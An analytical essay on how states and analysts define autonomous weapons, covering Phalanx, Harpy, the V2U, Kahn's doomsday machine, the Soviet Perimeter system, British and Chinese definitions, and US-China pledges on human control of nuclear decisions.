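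Autonomous terminal guidance addresses this weakness by letting the drone finish an attack without the link. Ukraine used it in Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. A quadcopter that lost its signal could then adjust its path, identify and prioritise targets with computer vision, and detonate on impact. On this account, people selected the targets, so the drones were semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's sense, even if some of them flew the last stretch without a signal. Phalanx is more autonomous by this measure, although its technology is decades older.

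A stronger candidate is the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia has used since February 2025. It can reportedly work without a radio link and use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. If so, it meets the US definition. The claim that it selects targets comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The claim is plausible, but it is less well supported than the claims that Russia uses the V2U and that the weapon carries its own sensors and software. The evidence is also much thinner than for Phalanx, whose maker and users have described for decades how it works. The account also doesn't establish how Russian crews limit the V2U's search or which classes of target they load.

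Experts also describe the V2U inconsistently. According to CSIS, nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the same paper, CSIS writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements could be true if they use different standards. CSIS uses end-to-end autonomy to mean that a person gives the drone a goal, and the drone plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike. A drone could fall short of that and still select and engage targets. But the paper doesn't draw this distinction, so a reader could conclude either that Russia has fielded full autonomy or that it hasn't.

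Manufacturers' statements don't settle such questions, because a company can gain by making its product sound either more autonomous or less. Just Security gives an example of each. The American company Anduril advertises teams of Altius drones that recognise targets and coordinate attacks under a single operator, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision when an Altius finds a possible target. The Turkish company STM has played down the autonomy of its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 UN report described the drone's use against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to the operator. Some analysts concluded from this that it had been fully autonomous, which STM disputed.

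The directive's categories also depend on things an outsider can't see. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to attack only targets an operator has selected, and that intention may exist only in a training manual.

### Is the definition too broad?

The US definition is arguably too broad. It covers Phalanx, which ships have carried for more than forty years, and it seems to cover mines and old homing missiles. If all of these are autonomous weapons, the term does little to show what AI has changed.

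The objection is weaker than it looks, because the directive explicitly does not apply to mines, and most "fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous, since a person selects the target before launch. However, the exclusion of mines only limits the directive's scope, and the definition might still include some of them. Some naval mines compare the sound of a passing ship with stored patterns, which looks a lot like identifying a target. A landmine that explodes under any sufficient weight does not identify a target, so the definition would include it only under a generous reading of "select".

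A broad definition is right for Harpy, Phalanx and larger air defence systems with automatic modes, such as the American Aegis and Patriot, if the rules attached to it are basic. The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing, trained operators, a legal review and clear procedures for switching the weapon off. These requirements make sense even for an old gun like Phalanx, which accidentally hit the USS Missouri in 1991. The two rounds of senior approval, which take the most time, apply to a narrower group of weapons. The Pentagon can therefore use a wide definition without requiring special permission for every ship's gun. States at the Geneva talks have worked with similar wording.

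A broad definition is harder to defend in a ban than in rules for testing. A ban on every weapon that selects and engages targets would cover Phalanx, so a state that uses Phalanx would probably refuse to sign or demand exceptions. That state could reasonably want a narrower definition for the ban and a broad one for testing.

Others think the definition is too narrow, or at least that people read it too narrowly. CSIS wants it to cover any software that can select and engage targets, including programs that direct a whole force of drones. This is a good point about where decisions happen, because people tend to look for autonomy in the drone, but the program that assigns targets to hundreds of drones may matter more. However, the paper would also include any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is a much less clear test than selecting and engaging targets because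 it might cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

That test still needs work for borderline cases. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected. The drones may have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous weapons during the mission, without a software change or a new order.

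### Whether these weapons call for a higher tier

The select-and-engage definition puts Phalanx in the same class as a future drone that might search a whole country for weeks. The two raise very different risks, so it would be useful to distinguish weapons by how long they operate, how large an area they cover, how wide a class of targets they may attack, and whether anyone can stop them. Phalanx protects the water around one ship, while Harpy searches a larger area for as long as its fuel lasts, and nobody can call the basic version back.

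These are all matters of degree, and a regulator could limit each of them without a new top tier. The directive already sets such limits in general terms. Scharre reads its rule on time and area to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in either. But the rule contains no figures, so limits of a month and a whole province might be acceptable if they matched the commander's intentions.

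Limits like these would not capture a change in the kind of decision the machine makes. A commander might tell a drone to stop supplies from reaching the front and let it decide whether to attack trucks, bridges or fuel depots. The drone would then be choosing the class of target, which people choose for both Harpy and Phalanx. A tier for weapons that make this choice would be useful, since it would mark a real step beyond the weapons in service. The proposed definition requires much more. A commander still gave the drone its purpose, and people still decided to field and launch it, so it would fall outside the top tier along with Phalanx.

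A system in the proposed tier could not pass the American review. Officials approve a weapon for an intended set of missions, and a substantial change to those missions requires a new approval. A system that created its own missions would have no such set to approve, or would need a new review for each mission it created. The White House memorandum that ordered the update also requires military AI to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives".

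The review is incompatible with the proposed definition because it requires three officials to decide whether to field the system. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver is also a human decision made after the decision to build.

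## Automatic nuclear retaliation: the doomsday machine and Perimeter

Under the proposed definition, people decide only whether to build the system. The weapons that come closest to this are machines that would retaliate against a nuclear attack by themselves, because they are designed to act when nobody is left to give an order.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a doomsday machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn supposed that a country could build a device that would destroy all human life for perhaps $10 billion. The device would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer that received data from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device.

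An ordinary threat of retaliation depends on somebody carrying it out, so an attacker may hope that the victim's leaders will die first or lose their nerve. Kahn's machine removes that hope, because a Soviet leader who ordered an attack would automatically kill the whole Soviet population. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, the machine would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack.

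According to the Hudson Institute, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is too inexorable to be controllable. Nobody could intervene if a programmer typed the wrong number or five bombs went off by accident. Kahn rejected the machine mainly because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He also doubted that any government would pay billions to give a few individuals such power over the world, so giving leaders a reliable switch would not have satisfied him.

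Kahn also described a more ambitious version, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", to deter lesser offences. Its computer would monitor world affairs, compare Soviet conduct with a published list of forbidden acts, and blow up the world at the first violation. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine, and the first rule on each side's list would probably forbid the other side from having one.

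Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation, recalls in a book excerpt on the broadcaster WTTW's website that Kahn thought he could design a doomsday machine that would be relatively cheap and take up to ten years to produce. If Kahn was right, engineers could have built one, and none exists because governments did not want it.

### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners had a reason to consider automatic retaliation. David Hoffman, the journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the Soviet system, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders in the late 1970s began to fear "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could respond. The United States was then preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe.

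They also had little time. Varfolomei Korobushin, a general formerly responsible for the Soviet missile forces' control systems, described the timetable to American interviewers in 1992. Satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the military considered an attack confirmed only after radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. An order from Moscow then took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study by a Pentagon contractor that the National Security Archive published in 2009.

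The Soviet answer was Perimeter, which Russians also nicknamed the Dead Hand. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who specialised in military communications, had the job of perfecting it. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes it as "partially automatic" and gives 1985 as the year it went on combat duty. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. In Blair's account, it works in five steps:

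1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in a bunker south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Equipment at the station checks whether it has lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both are true, the equipment forms a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.
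4. Communications rockets at those sites record the order and launch themselves.
5. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets broadcast signals that fire the nuclear missiles directly, without any action by local crews.

Blair dated a rehearsal to 13 November 1984, when US intelligence saw two Soviet missiles take off 40 minutes apart. The first was a communications rocket. Its signal launched the second, an intercontinental missile that flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

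Yarynich later described similar checks but a different final step. Once someone switched it on, Perimeter used seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them, it checked whether the link to the General Staff still worked. If the link worked and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to the people on duty in the bunker.

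### Who would give the order

The accounts disagree mainly about this last step. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". Hoffman describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped underground bunker who would have to decide whether to launch the communications rockets. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a magazine article, refers to a single man with a launch button.

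There was also a plan for a system without such a crew. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the same American interviewers in 1993 that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger. It used seismic, light and radiation sensors, and would launch the communications rockets if the leadership was dead or out of contact. The director of Surikov's institute and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved the design, but Marshal Akhromeev rejected it, apparently after becoming Chief of the General Staff in September 1984. According to Hines and colleagues' record of the interview, he acted on Korobushin's advice.

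Korobushin, however, had described an automatic system as already "in place" nine months earlier. He said it would respond to a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and that people would activate it only in a crisis.

| Witness | Was an automatic trigger built? | Who or what orders the launch |
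|---|---|---|
| Korobushin (1992) | Yes, but it is off outside a crisis | The equipment |
| Danilevich, a General Staff adviser (1992) | No, because the military thought it too dangerous | Not applicable |
| Surikov (1993) | No, Akhromeev rejected it | Not applicable |
| Blair (1993) | Yes, with a small team for mechanical steps | The equipment |
| Yarynich (2009) | No | Whoever is on duty in the bunker |
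| Hoffman (2009) | No, planners considered it and backed away | Three duty officers |

The evidence favours a human crew. Yarynich worked on the system itself, and Surikov had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design. Blair later called the system "semi-automatic". When his first account appeared, other specialists thought it unlikely but "by no means impossible", according to The Independent. Korobushin may have meant only that crews at the missile silos did not have to push a button, which is common to every account. The records of his interview and Surikov's are summaries made from notes, so their exact wording can't settle the matter.

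The dates also fit this reading. If Akhromeev rejected the automatic trigger in late 1984, the communications rockets could still have gone on duty a few months later with officers in the bunker. "Dead Hand" would then refer to both a trigger that nobody built and a system of rockets that Russia still had in 2011, when the commander of its missile forces confirmed that Perimeter was in service.

### What the bunker crew adds

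A crew that can refuse to launch gives people some influence up to the launch, but perhaps not much. The officers would be underground and cut off from their superiors, and would know little beyond what the sensors reported. If they always launched when the sensors reported an attack and the link to their superiors was dead, Douer and Meyer's formula would put their share of responsibility at zero, even though they were in the loop.

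The United States dealt with the same fear by giving more people the authority to launch. According to Blair, American commanders could order nuclear retaliation under similar conditions, if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such a commander might at least have sources of information that an automatic system lacked.

Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he says in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose to wait for confirmation. Perimeter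 would not have reacted to that warning alone, because it detected explosions, not launches. On this view, automating retaliation gives people more time to decide whether a warning is real. The argument is plausible, but Yarynich helped build the system, and he assumes that a frightened leader would trust it enough to wait.

Perimeter's purpose may help explain its secrecy, since a system meant to calm its own side's leaders can work in secret. A doomsday machine has to be public to deter anyone, which is why the hidden one in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is useless as a deterrent.

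### Almost no influence, and no task

Surikov's automatic version is the best test of how the three conditions relate. Once the General Staff had switched it on and the attack had cut the links to Moscow, no person could have changed what it did, so run-time influence would have been close to zero over a decision that might have killed hundreds of millions of people.

Yet an automatic Perimeter would have created no task. People had already decided that the Soviet Union should retaliate, what would count as an attack, and which missiles would fly, and they had loaded the targets into the missiles. Phalanx at least picks out the missile it shoots at, while an automatic Perimeter would only have checked a few readings and passed on an order that its makers had prepared. Like a landmine, it would have met the condition on influence but not even partly met the condition on tasks.

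Kahn's machine separates them even more sharply because it also nearly meets the building condition. Once its owners have connected it, nobody has anything left to decide. Every version of Perimeter fails that condition because somebody has to switch it on in a crisis. Korobushin's answer about earthquakes suggests that requiring a person to switch it on was the main safeguard against an accident.

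A government ban based on the proposed definition would cover only systems that create their own tasks. It would therefore permit an automatic Perimeter and even Kahn's doomsday machine, though few people would want a rule on full military autonomy to allow either.

### The designer's influence

It is odd to say that people have negligible influence over a machine when they have fixed both its trigger and its response. Suppose that Kahn's sensors have detected three explosions. The machine will kill everyone if the engineers set the threshold at three, but not if they set it at five. There is no operator in either case, so the engineers' choice of threshold, possibly made decades earlier, decides the outcome.

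A person can have this kind of influence without having control. An engineer who types 1 instead of 5 by mistake has an enormous influence on what happens but no control over it. Kahn objected to the lack of control, because nobody could correct the machine when events turned out differently from what its makers expected.

The same argument seems to apply to anything people build. The designers of a machine that launched missiles at random would still have chosen the odds and the missiles. If the machine instead learned from examples when to launch, they would have chosen the examples, the measure of success and the weapons it could use. So probably no built system satisfies the wider reading of "negligible human influence", which includes the design stage. An automatic Perimeter would satisfy the run-time reading once somebody had activated it.

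Defenders of the wider reading can reasonably reply that a designer's influence fades as the machine's behaviour becomes harder to foresee. General Danilevich made a related point in an interview with Hines and colleagues. Planners could put 2,000 scenarios on paper, he said, but the real situation would certainly be the 2,001st, so leaders had to decide at the time, even if they had only minutes. If a machine decides instead, its designers never considered the case it faces, and it seems wrong to say that they settled the result.

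The reply fails for Perimeter, because designers can fail to foresee a situation and still know what their machine would do in it. Suppose a large meteor exploded over Moscow during a crisis and cut the link to the General Staff. Even if nobody had planned for that, an engineer who knew the strength of the flash, the pressure and the radiation could work out whether an automatic system would launch, because it would still be following thresholds its designers had set.

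The designers of the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine would write the list of forbidden acts, but the computer would have to judge whether an ambiguous event, such as a coup by officers with Soviet friends, belonged on it. Two of the designers might disagree about what the computer would conclude. A rough test of their control would be to describe a series of new situations to them and ask them to predict whether the machine will act. If they are right in 95 cases out of 100, their choices still largely govern it. If they do no better than a coin toss, they have almost no influence left over its particular decisions.

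Even then, the reply is only partly successful. By this standard, a machine would become more autonomous if its makers skipped testing it, because they would be less able to predict its behaviour. And designers who can't predict which action a machine will take have still decided which actions are open to it. For example, they decide whether to connect an unpredictable computer to a siren, where it would be a nuisance, or to nuclear missiles, where it could end the world. Foreseeability is also relevant to who is responsible for an unexpected outcome, but designers can influence that outcome whether or not they deserve blame for it.

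The definition would therefore be clearer if it said "run-time influence" and dealt with unpredictable behaviour separately.

### Pledges on human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point.

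The sentence plainly conflicts with a machine like Kahn's, but it does not specify when a human has to decide. If a leader switched on an automatic Perimeter in a crisis, a government could argue that a human had already decided to retaliate if an attack came. A stricter reading would require a person to decide after the attack, with the power to refuse. Russia, which built Perimeter, was not a party to the statement.

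Two years later, the principle is widely supported but not binding. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the principle necessary but insufficient because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account. The same magazine's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into "operational safeguards".

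Diplomacy in 2026 has repeated the principle more than developed it. After Xi visited the White House in September, China's account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) reads those words as echoing the 2024 statement and notes that the AI dialogue agreed at that meeting has no means of enforcement or verification. In the same month, American and Chinese security experts proposed safeguards for military AI that would build on the 2024 principle, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi also discussed human involvement in military AI, and the United States, China and Russia jointly reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They announced no arms control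 commitments, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding commitment to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Engineers would set these limits at design time, like Kahn's threshold, but to stop a launch. A pledge about who gives the order would not address Kimball's other concern, which is that leaders may keep the final decision while software chooses the options they see and shortens their time to think.

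## British and Chinese definitions of full autonomy

Britain and China have set a much higher threshold for autonomy than the United States, whose definition covers a ship's gun from 1980. In 2017, Britain reserved the term for machines that understand what a commander wants. In 2022, China suggested banning weapons with five characteristics, including some that few armed forces would want. The proposed definition also sets a high threshold, so many of the same objections apply to it.

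### Britain's definition, 2011 to 2017

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MoD) defined an autonomous system in a 2011 note on unmanned aircraft, published partly to start a discussion. As Wyatt recounts in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, such a system could understand "higher level intent and direction", and people might not be able to predict its individual actions. The MoD replaced the note with *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), dropping the more speculative material but keeping a very similar definition as official doctrine.

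Under the 2017 doctrine, an automated system responds to its sensors by following fixed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It chooses among several ways of bringing about a desired state, based on that understanding and what it perceives around it. It can do this without depending on human oversight and control, "although these may still be present".

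Armies already expect this kind of understanding from officers. A commander might tell a captain to keep a road open until Friday, explain why, and leave the captain to decide where to put the checkpoints. A drone that could act on the same order would be autonomous in the British sense. Harpy and Phalanx would only be automated, because each compares signals with criteria that people set in advance.

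The MoD stated in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". It added that such systems did not exist and were unlikely to exist for many years, "if at all". It also warned staff that manufacturers often call a product autonomous when the British military would call it automated. Britain could therefore buy a drone that its maker advertised as autonomous without contradicting its stated policy.

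### The Lords' criticism and the current position

In April 2018, a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*. The committee found that definitions of autonomous weapons varied significantly between countries and organisations, Airforce Technology reported. It recommended aligning the British definition with those of other countries. The government replied in June that the MoD had no plans to change its definition.

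The MoD was already softening its language elsewhere. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) found "some welcome flexibility" in an MoD paper on how people and machines work together, and said pressure from campaigners and parliamentarians, especially the Lords committee, had probably caused it. But the group still criticised Britain's promise not to develop autonomous weapons, arguing in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that a "narrow and futuristic" definition undermined it.

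Academics made similar points to a later parliamentary inquiry. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, objected that the definition set a technical bar that might be unattainable and differed from many other states' definitions. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, thought the definition seemed to cover only weapons under the overall control of some highly sophisticated future AI. That would explain how the MoD could so readily give an assurance that it had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

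In 2022, the MoD replaced the 2017 doctrine with *UK Air Power*. According to Lundgren and Wood, the new definition is less strict but still narrower than the American one. The pledge now covers "armed autonomous aircraft systems" rather than fully autonomous weapons of every kind, though this may only be because the publication is about air power.

A separate 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons targeting, according to Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*. This standard depends on what people do, not on what the machine understands, so it is easier to apply to existing weapons. But "appropriate" is as vague here as in the Pentagon's directive. British officials also have not settled on one meaning of autonomy. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, cites a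 definition from the MoD's laboratory that requires only that a system use AI to determine its own course of action.

In February 2026, the MoD began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems. Later that year Al Carns, then armed forces minister, suggested that exceptional circumstances might justify taking humans out of targeting decisions. He insisted that this was consistent with current policy, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. He may well be right, since a promise of appropriate human involvement doesn't guarantee that a person will approve each attack.

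Britain is also spending more on these systems. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, put the figure in the latest defence investment plan at over $6.6 billion by 2030, and called for mandatory testing and more openness about how the military uses AI. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticised the MoD for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to automate more of its targeting. Without such records, it would be hard to tell whether the new systems were killing more or fewer civilians.

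The British government's public position is now about responsible use in general. In October, an MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), mentions a UN resolution, work with NATO allies and "practical risk-reduction measures", but doesn't define autonomy or rule out any class of weapon.

### The empty hangar

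The researcher Heather Roff credits the MoD with the phrase "Empty Hangar Problem", which is directly relevant to self-created tasks. In HuffPost's *Experts Weigh In On Autonomous Weapons*, Roff describes people looking into a hangar, finding the aircraft missing and realising that "it's decided to go to war today". Roff thinks this will never happen, because humans will always be the ones who decide to use these systems.

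Roff criticized the phrase "human in the loop". If a person always decides whether to use a weapon, there is always a human in some loop, so the phrase does little to distinguish safe weapons from dangerous ones. Roff would rather ask how large the weapon's task is, how much the commander knows before deploying it, and how much time and distance separate the decision to deploy it from the use of force. A weapon that roams for a week might worry Roff a great deal even though an officer launched it.

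The missing aircraft fits the proposed definition almost exactly, because nobody put it into service, switched it on or gave it a mission. If the MoD and Roff are right, the top tier will stay empty even if engineers learn how to build such a machine, because no air force would leave an armed and fuelled aircraft free to start a war.

Roff had also looked for goal-setting in real weapons. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) describes a database of 284 deployed systems that Roff compiled from public sources. Roff recorded about 20 capabilities for each system and grouped them into three indices: moving by itself, finding targets, and "self-determination", which includes setting goals and planning. Most smart weapons scored high on the first two, but few if any had self-determination capabilities. The data are ten years old and cover only manufacturers in Russia, China,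 the United States, France and Germany, so they leave out Harpy. They still suggest that weapons that set goals were rare or absent in 2016.

However, a hangar could be empty without any machine deciding to go to war. Suppose an air force orders a group of drones to protect its airspace for a year and leaves them ready to fly. One night, a drone detects an intruder and takes off. Nobody ordered that flight, but it is a derived task because people gave the drones their purpose and put them on duty.

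Conversely, an officer might send a drone on a routine patrol, and the drone might then leave its route for a purpose of its own. The hangar would be empty for an ordinary reason, yet the drone would have created an original task. The MoD's remark is therefore good evidence against the building condition, but much weaker evidence that a machine will never create tasks after it is launched.

### China's five characteristics

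China presented its definition at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2016, it supported a binding protocol on the use of these weapons. A position paper it released in April 2018 no longer supported a protocol and characterised the weapons "very narrowly", according to Lawfare. A few days later, the Chinese delegation called for a ban, but only on using them.

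CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) points out that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. The two announcements did not strictly conflict, because China had not offered to stop development, but they suggest that it expected to keep working on autonomous weapons whatever happened in Geneva.

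*China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes the five characteristics from the 2018 paper. They reappear with small changes in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022):

1. **Lethality:** the weapon carries a large enough payload, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** there is an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
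3. **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the operation once it has started.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution:** the weapon learns from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities to a degree "exceeding human expectations".

In China's 2018 paper, the list described lethal autonomous weapons in general, so a weapon that people could switch off would not have counted as one. In the 2022 paper, it described only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Weapons in the second group, which China calls "acceptable", may be highly autonomous as long as they are always under human control, can be suspended at any time, and comply with the law of war. China wants states to ban the unacceptable weapons together and to decide individually how to regulate the acceptable ones.

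Under the autonomy characteristic, the weapon already has a task and executes it without human intervention. Elsewhere, the 2022 paper explicitly describes the purpose of autonomy as helping weapons to accomplish "the battlefield missions assigned by human beings". The evolution characteristic comes closest to self-created tasks, but it concerns a weapon's abilities, not where its tasks come from. A reconnaissance drone that unexpectedly learned to ram other aircraft would have a new function, but it might still use that function only on missions that people gave it.

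Wyatt observes that China did not specify how much a "task" includes. It could be one decision to use force, the acquisition of a target or a whole deployment. For example, a commander might send a drone on a week's patrol and review its orders each morning. If each attack is a task, the drone may execute many tasks without human intervention. If the whole patrol is one task, the commander intervenes in it every day, so the drone lacks the autonomy characteristic.

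China's *Working paper* (2025) supports further talks and a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns, but doesn't mention the five characteristics.

### Whether a weapon must have all five

The 2022 paper is slightly ambiguous about whether a weapon needs all five characteristics to count as unacceptable. The list begins "should include but not limited to", which could mean that it is incomplete or that its items are examples. But the next paragraph, which suggests a ban, refers to weapons "with all of the five characteristics". One characteristic alone could hardly be enough, because every rifle is lethal and would then be unacceptable. The natural reading is that the suggested ban applies only to weapons with all five.

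No familiar weapon does:

| Characteristic | Phalanx, in automatic mode | Harpy, basic version | Ordinary landmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No, the crew can intervene | Yes, after launch | Yes, after people lay it |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes | Yes, in most cases |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No, it seeks certain radars | Yes |
| Evolution | No | No | No |

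Harpy fits neither of China's two groups. It doesn't meet the definition of unacceptable because it chooses its targets by type and doesn't learn, and it doesn't meet the definition of acceptable because nobody can suspend the basic version after launch. China could close this gap by treating every weapon that people can't stop as unacceptable, but it would then have to defend a much wider ban.

The ban is also easy to avoid because a weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under it. A manufacturer could add a radio stop command, and the weapon would no longer count as impossible to terminate, even if an enemy could easily jam the signal. Since the 1990s, crews have launched Harpys without a way to deactivate them, so Wyatt is too confident in thinking it highly unlikely that a state would deploy such a weapon. States seem to accept one when its task is narrow and its fuel runs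 out within hours.

Wyatt notes that international humanitarian law already forbids weapons that nobody can use discriminately. Because China's definition includes indiscriminate killing, every weapon under its ban would already be unlawful. A specific treaty could still make the rule clearer and harder to deny, but it would not require any state to give up a lawful weapon.

### Comparing the three conditions

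| Condition | Proposed definition | British doctrine (2017) | China's unacceptable weapons (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The system creates its own | The system works out how to fulfil what people intend | The system executes a task; elsewhere, people assign its missions |
| Human influence | Negligible | The system doesn't depend on oversight, but people may oversee it | None during the task, and nobody can stop it |
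| Building | People decide only whether to build it | People may make any of the later decisions | People may make every decision before the task starts |

The British definition comes closer to describing a system that creates its own tasks, but it concerns tasks derived from a commander's intent. For example, the machine decides to block a bridge because a commander wants the road closed. Understanding "intent and direction" would be pointless if nobody had an intention or gave a direction. An aircraft that went to war by itself might meet the wording if it could also understand orders, but it would not be doing what the definition describes.

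China's wording is stricter about human influence. The British definition would allow an officer to watch an autonomous system's every move and be ready to take over, while China's definition of an unacceptable system requires that no human be involved from the start of a task to its end. The evolution in China's definition also weakens the designers' influence, since they can't foresee what the weapon will learn to do, though they would still have chosen its first abilities and its payload.

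Neither government adopted anything like the building condition. Britain expected commanders to give autonomous systems their orders, and China's wording allows for an officer who chooses the weapon, the place and the moment of launch.

A machine that planned and fought its own campaigns would meet the proposed definition of full autonomy even if it chose its targets carefully and never learned anything new. China's ban would not cover it, because it would lack two of China's five characteristics. A treaty that treated the highest level of autonomy and the most unacceptable weapons as the same thing would therefore miss some dangerous machines.

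### The charge that the category is empty

Critics argue that such thresholds let a state renounce weapons that nobody has while it develops the ones that armies want. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) objects to definitions that depend on "full autonomy" or "superhuman learning". One definition it cites, worded much like China's, requires a system to expand its capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. The paper argues that these thresholds exclude most deployed and near-term systems, and so prevent oversight of weapons already in use.

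They list 26 military systems with uncrewed or AI capabilities, 14 of them already deployed. The list includes the Russian Lancet drone and Lavender, an Israeli program that helps choose targets. China's ban would cover one of these systems only if it killed indiscriminately, learned in unexpected ways and was impossible to stop.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would require extra oversight for systems that both need machine learning to function, in a way that creates risks specific to AI, and contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force. Lavender could qualify even though it does not fire anything. Harpy probably would not, because they consider its simple radar-seeking predictable. These criteria set a more practical threshold for oversight, but they would be far too broad for a ban because they cover programs that only advise a human commander.

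A high threshold for full autonomy can exclude weapons that kill without human involvement. Cole and Wilkinson note that a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from such a weapon. A drone can do this without understanding a commander's intentions or expanding its abilities. If this one worked like most target-recognition systems, neither the 2017 British pledge nor China's ban would have applied to it.

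Lundgren and Wood object instead that such wording settles in advance whether the weapons exist and whether they are lawful. Armed forces must test weapons before fielding them, but they can't properly test a machine that keeps changing its behaviour during use. Under a definition that requires such learning, autonomous weapons are therefore almost impossible to field lawfully. The objection applies to China's 2018 list, which described autonomous weapons in general. It has less force against the 2022 list, which was meant to identify unacceptable weapons.

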